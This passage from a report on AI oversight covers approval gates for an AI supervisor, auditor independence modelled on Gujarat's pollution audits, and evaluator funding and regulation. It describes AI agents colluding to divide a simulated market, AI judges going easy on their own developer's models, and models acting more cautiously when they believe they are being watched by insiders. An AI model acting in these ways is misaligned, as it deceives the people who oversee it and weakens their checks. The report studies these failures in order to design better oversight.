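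The company drafts version 42, which counts such hints as advice. Before signing, the outside approver tests it on a fresh set of hints and on harmless questions such as "How are you getting on with the new tablets?" If the new version holds most of the harmless questions, it is too strict. A counsellor also has to contact the user, because correcting the policy doesn't undo the advice he received.

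### Immediate stops and slower steering

A gate adds delay, and a wellness service may have only seconds to respond to someone in danger. In Gosmar and Dahl's test on a laptop, Gemma took about 9.5 seconds to process each message. At that speed, one laptop would take around 26 hours to process the wellness service's 10,000 daily replies. Faster computers would help, but waiting for a person to approve every intervention would still be much too slow.

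The gate can avoid most of this delay by requiring approval only for actions that change what users hear later, such as a new message, a lasting ban on a topic or a recommendation for a particular service. The supervisor may still hold a reply or trigger the crisis message immediately. Stopping a reply by mistake usually delays only that reply, which a counsellor can release, while a mistaken policy change could affect thousands of conversations before anyone notices.

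Putting the gate on policy changes limits how often people have to approve something. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant approval leads to fatigue and superficial consent, and recommends checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse. A request to change the policy might arrive once a week, so a reviewer could examine it properly.

The distinction isn't perfect, because a supervisor can steer by stopping enough individual replies. If it holds every reply that mentions free clinics, it has in effect banned the topic. The gate can count holds by topic and alert a reviewer if the number for one topic suddenly triples. Prégent and Grinbaum's list includes this kind of monitoring, to detect systematic censorship or bias. The supervisor can still stop replies while the reviewer investigates.

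Immediate stops can also do harm, so the approved wording needs as much care as the rule that triggers it. A standard message may feel cold to someone who has just described suicidal thoughts. The mental-health practitioners who advised Copewell agreed that too many and too few crisis responses both have serious consequences, and that the response should acknowledge the person's feelings before referring them elsewhere.

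### Keeping ethical judgement out of the gate

A gate can easily turn into another overseer. Suppose one of its rules is that the overseer "must not influence users unduly". Someone has to decide which influence is undue, and if an AI system decides, that system needs an overseer too.

The gate's rules should therefore be ones that a simple program can check.

| Rule that needs a judge | Rule that a program can check |
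|---|---|
| The supervisor must not influence users unduly | Every message to a user is on the approved list |
| The supervisor must stay within its role | The supervisor's account cannot edit any instructions |
| Policy changes must be responsible | Each new version has a valid signature from outside the product team |
| The supervisor must be open to challenge | Each notice of a hold has a reference number and a review link |

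For this reason, some measures on Prégent and Grinbaum's list can't go into the gate. One is for organisations to define what separates legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation in their own context. That is a sensible task for the people who write the policy and audit the verdicts, but a simple program can't do it.

People still make the ethical judgements when they choose the approved wording, review a new policy or decide an appeal. A checkable rule covers less than the principle behind it, since a supervisor could send only approved messages and still influence users unduly. The paired tests and planted cases are meant to catch some of what the rules miss.

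### Written rules against collusion

The operator can also tell both judges not to collude with each other or with the agents, and to report any request for leniency. This is worth doing because it takes little effort, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can't replace enforcement.

Pairs of AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated market with two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product and faced little competition. The researchers compared firms under no special rules, firms whose instructions banned collusion, and firms subject to outside enforcement. Under enforcement, a separate program looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, fines and eventually suspensions, but firms could return to good standing.

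Each version ran 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without special rules and 5.6% of runs with enforcement. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

The firms under enforcement also received regular notices about their status and possible penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties themselves. The enforcing program looked for the same kind of market pattern that the researchers then measured, so both might have missed a subtler form of collusion.

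The result applies only partly to AI judges. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if the chance of detection multiplied by the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. If collusion earns a firm 100 a round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the expected loss must be at least 400. An AI judge has no profits to lose, and its leniency may not be a response to incentives. The wellness company can instead block messages between the judges and the agents, and replace a judge that repeatedly approves planted violations.

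## Who appoints, pays and checks the overseer

The gate relies on people outside the product team to approve policy changes, judge sampled replies and audit the log. The wellness company would normally choose and pay these people and the supplier of its supervisor. Factory and financial auditors have long worked for the businesses they check, and one field experiment measured how this affects their reports.

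### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Private audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), less than the cost of a proper set of measurements.

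Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
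- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

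The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Factory emissions also fell. Roughly six months after the last audits, they were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories the lottery assigned them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement in reporting did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

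Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks leaves room for bribes, back-checks without a lottery leave lenient auditors with more clients, and a lottery does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Some dishonesty remained under the package, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

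### What carries over to an AI overseer

Several wellness apps could pay into a common fund, whose managers would choose each app's auditor by lot. Choosing the supervisor by lot would be harder, because an app cannot easily replace a component built into its service. The second judge in the gate would be easier to replace, since it only reads the same inputs and returns a verdict.

Back-checks are in one respect easier for AI than for factories, because a counsellor who rechecks a verdict can read exactly the same transcript the supervisor read. A factory's emissions can change between two visits, and the typical back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit.

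But a counsellor has no instrument that measures whether a reply was ethical, and violations are much rarer than they were in Gujarat. About 44% of the engineers' readings in the Gujarat comparison group were over the limit, so even a few back-checks could expose a dishonest auditor. In the earlier example with 100 violations a day, the supervisor passes 9,877 replies, of which 17 are violations. Rechecking 1,500 of those replies at random would find only two or three violations on average, so random back-checks would need to be combined with planted cases.

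Paying for accuracy could motivate the company that supplies the judge, though not the judge itself, as explained in the discussion of Tirole's model. The supplier might then train its model to please the people who recheck its decisions. Its pay would also depend on whether the strict psychiatrist or the lenient one did the rechecking. Paying only for cases on which several checkers agree would reduce both problems, but the supplier would then have no financial incentive to get disputed cases right.

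The lottery works less well for AI oversight. It breaks the tie between an auditor and a client, but it cannot remove the mistakes that AI judges share because they were trained similarly. It also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas the main association of AI evaluators has twelve members. An evaluator that keeps drawing the same few companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

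Finally, the factories had reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. An honest audit of an AI supervisor would probably change much less if nobody had the power to act on it.

### When one developer supplies both the system and its judge

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the EU discussion forum Futurium, complains that AI developers profit both from the systems they sell and from the tools that monitor those systems. It compares this to the credit-rating business before 2008, in which companies paid for their own ratings.

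Suppose the wellness company pays a developer $1 million a year for the model behind its agents and $50,000 for the model behind its supervisor. If the company buys its agents elsewhere because of problems the supervisor flags, the developer loses twenty times what it earns from the supervisor. Even if nobody tells them to be lenient, the developer's staff may put less effort into making the supervisor strict about habits they trained into the agents.

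Some developers supply both the AI system and its overseer. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the judge that approves its commands. OpenAI offers chat models and safeguard models that can check them, and one of its models did most of the reading in the investigation of OpenAI's own agents.

Harm from such arrangements is harder to document. The Futurium post does not name a vendor whose judge went easy on its own products for commercial reasons. Researchers have measured judges' leniency towards their own model, but this could come from shared training, with no commercial motive. Developers also have a reason to catch violations, because an agent that does serious damage can drive customers away. Anthropic, for its part, published its own judge's 17% miss rate.

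Developers defend their role by pointing to what they know and how quickly they can act. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors need access to material such as source code and training data to uncover failures it had not anticipated. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and supplement its expertise "in appropriate contexts".

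These are good reasons to let a developer supply a judge that has to act within seconds, but not to let it also choose who checks that judge later, because the developer can give access to people it did not choose.

### Licensed verifiers, insurers and public auditors

Under one proposal, governments would license private organisations to check AI companies. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They also expect licensing to create a profession outside the companies, which have most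 of the expertise today. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, so he has a stake in the proposal.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI in AI Frontiers, describes the case for private verifiers, which is that they are closer to the technology than any agency and can keep their standards current. But the essay objects that under the existing proposals, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, and a verifier with high standards could lose clients to a laxer one.

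Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there were licensed and reported to a regulator, but they still filed many false reports. However, the objection is about who chooses and pays the verifier, so a licensing scheme that assigned verifiers by lottery, paid them from a central fund and back-checked their reports would largely avoid it.

The essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake with its own money. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that bad medication advice from the wellness service will lead to a $2 million claim. Its expected cost is $40,000 a year. If a second judge would halve the risk, the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $20,000 for a company that installs one.

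Insurance is less useful against manipulation that nobody notices or sues over. If the supervisor steers 5,000 users into a $60 plan they don't need, the users lose $300,000 in total, but hardly any will make a claim. An insurer also has less reason to worry about damage that would exceed its capital. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, so verification has to come first. Insurance and verification could work together if the insurer, not the developer, chose the verifier.

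A public auditor does not depend on fees from the company it checks, but it has to recruit scarce experts. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Public inspection can also fail. The Gujarat High Court introduced private audits because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution rules.

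| Who does the checking | Who usually chooses the checker | Who pays | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer, in most current proposals | The developer | Problems that would cost the verifier a client |
| Liability insurer | The developer chooses the insurer, which could choose a verifier | The developer, through premiums | Harm that rarely leads to claims |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Varies, often charities | Whatever the developer withholds |
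| Public auditor | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Problems it lacks the staff or access to find |

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

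More than 100 people then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September by an association of evaluators. Among other conditions, the letter asks that:

- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it.
- No payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds.
- The evaluator keeps full editorial control, discloses conflicts of interest, and is open about its methods, access and terms.
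- Each company uses several evaluators and lets them report where they disagree.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work includes examining how OpenAI monitors its models, so they will check overseers as well as the models those overseers watch.

The use of four assessors fits the letter's call for several evaluators, but their editorial control is limited. The blogger thezvi describes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.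 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The right to report a refusal lets readers see that something is missing, but it does not help with information that never reaches the evaluator. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

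OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Staff who believe the two employees may tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI is right.

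Working closely with a company's staff can also make an evaluator less critical. In Krywko's article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Regular rotation would be a reasonable compromise. Four months leaves little time for close friendships, though it may be too short to learn how a large company works.

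Models may also treat insiders differently. Krywko describes a Transluce experiment that varied who a model believed it was talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests an AI supervisor through a staff account could get an overly favourable impression of it.

### The dispute over who funds the evaluators

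*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are not meaningfully independent, even without direct payments from AI companies. Many belong to a network funded by charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires who support the charities also invest in AI companies, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a co-founder of one member organisation, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI and worked for one of the charities. He asks how people would react if the evaluators of oil companies had similar ties to the oil industry.

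The Forum's letter only partly addresses this. It rules out ownership by AI companies and payments that depend on findings, but not donors who hold AI shares or staff who used to work at an AI company. Those ties would fall under its general request to disclose and mitigate conflicts. Evaluators also helped set this standard for themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Forum's chair is head of governance at Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor.

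Bak-Coleman expects defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public must be able to trust it.

However, selling shares removes one financial motive, and a map of connections doesn't show that those connections changed any findings. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, even if concern about future access shaped parts of it. A better test would plant known faults in a system, give that same system to evaluators with and without such ties, and compare their reports. Bak-Coleman's argument about public trust doesn't depend on the result, since people may distrust even an unbiased evaluator.

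It is still unclear who should pay instead. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors that depend on one client, hold shares in it or later take jobs there. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

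The closest match to the Gujarat arrangement would be a compulsory levy on AI companies, with one body distributing the money and assigning the evaluators. This would require a law, whereas charities can already pay evaluators.

### What current rules require

In the United States, much of this is still voluntary or at the proposal stage. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR reports that no regulation accompanies it. AI Frontiers describes a 2026 Connecticut law that goes further by creating a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

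California's SB 813 would have given developers more protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. According to AI Frontiers, the bill failed, but others like it will probably follow.

AI Frontiers describes these schemes as approving organisations, not the tools those organisations use. A verifier could therefore be formally independent of a developer but use that developer's model for most of its reading. A licensing rule could close this gap by requiring verifiers to disclose which models they use and how they tested them.

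Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, including by overriding or stopping them. It does not require those people to be independent of the company that built or runs the system. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

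Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers an AI overseer depends on what the overseer does. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules apply according to the field a system works in, what it does, and whose rights it affects. They class AI agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, so an overseer that approves or changes those agents' rankings would probably come under the same rules, while one that only checks the tone of marketing emails probably would not. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents.

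US banking has more experience of independent checks on models. Banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models such as those that estimate loan losses, until the Fed replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with enough expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. These reviewers can work for the bank, since the guidance puts the rigour of a review above its place in the organisation. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret, and consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

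All of this would be useful for an AI overseer, particularly one from the same vendor as the system it judges. But the guidance is not enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language-model judge. Under the guidance, banks should rely on their own risk management for such tools. According to KPMG (2026), the US banking agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI models, including generative and agentic ones.
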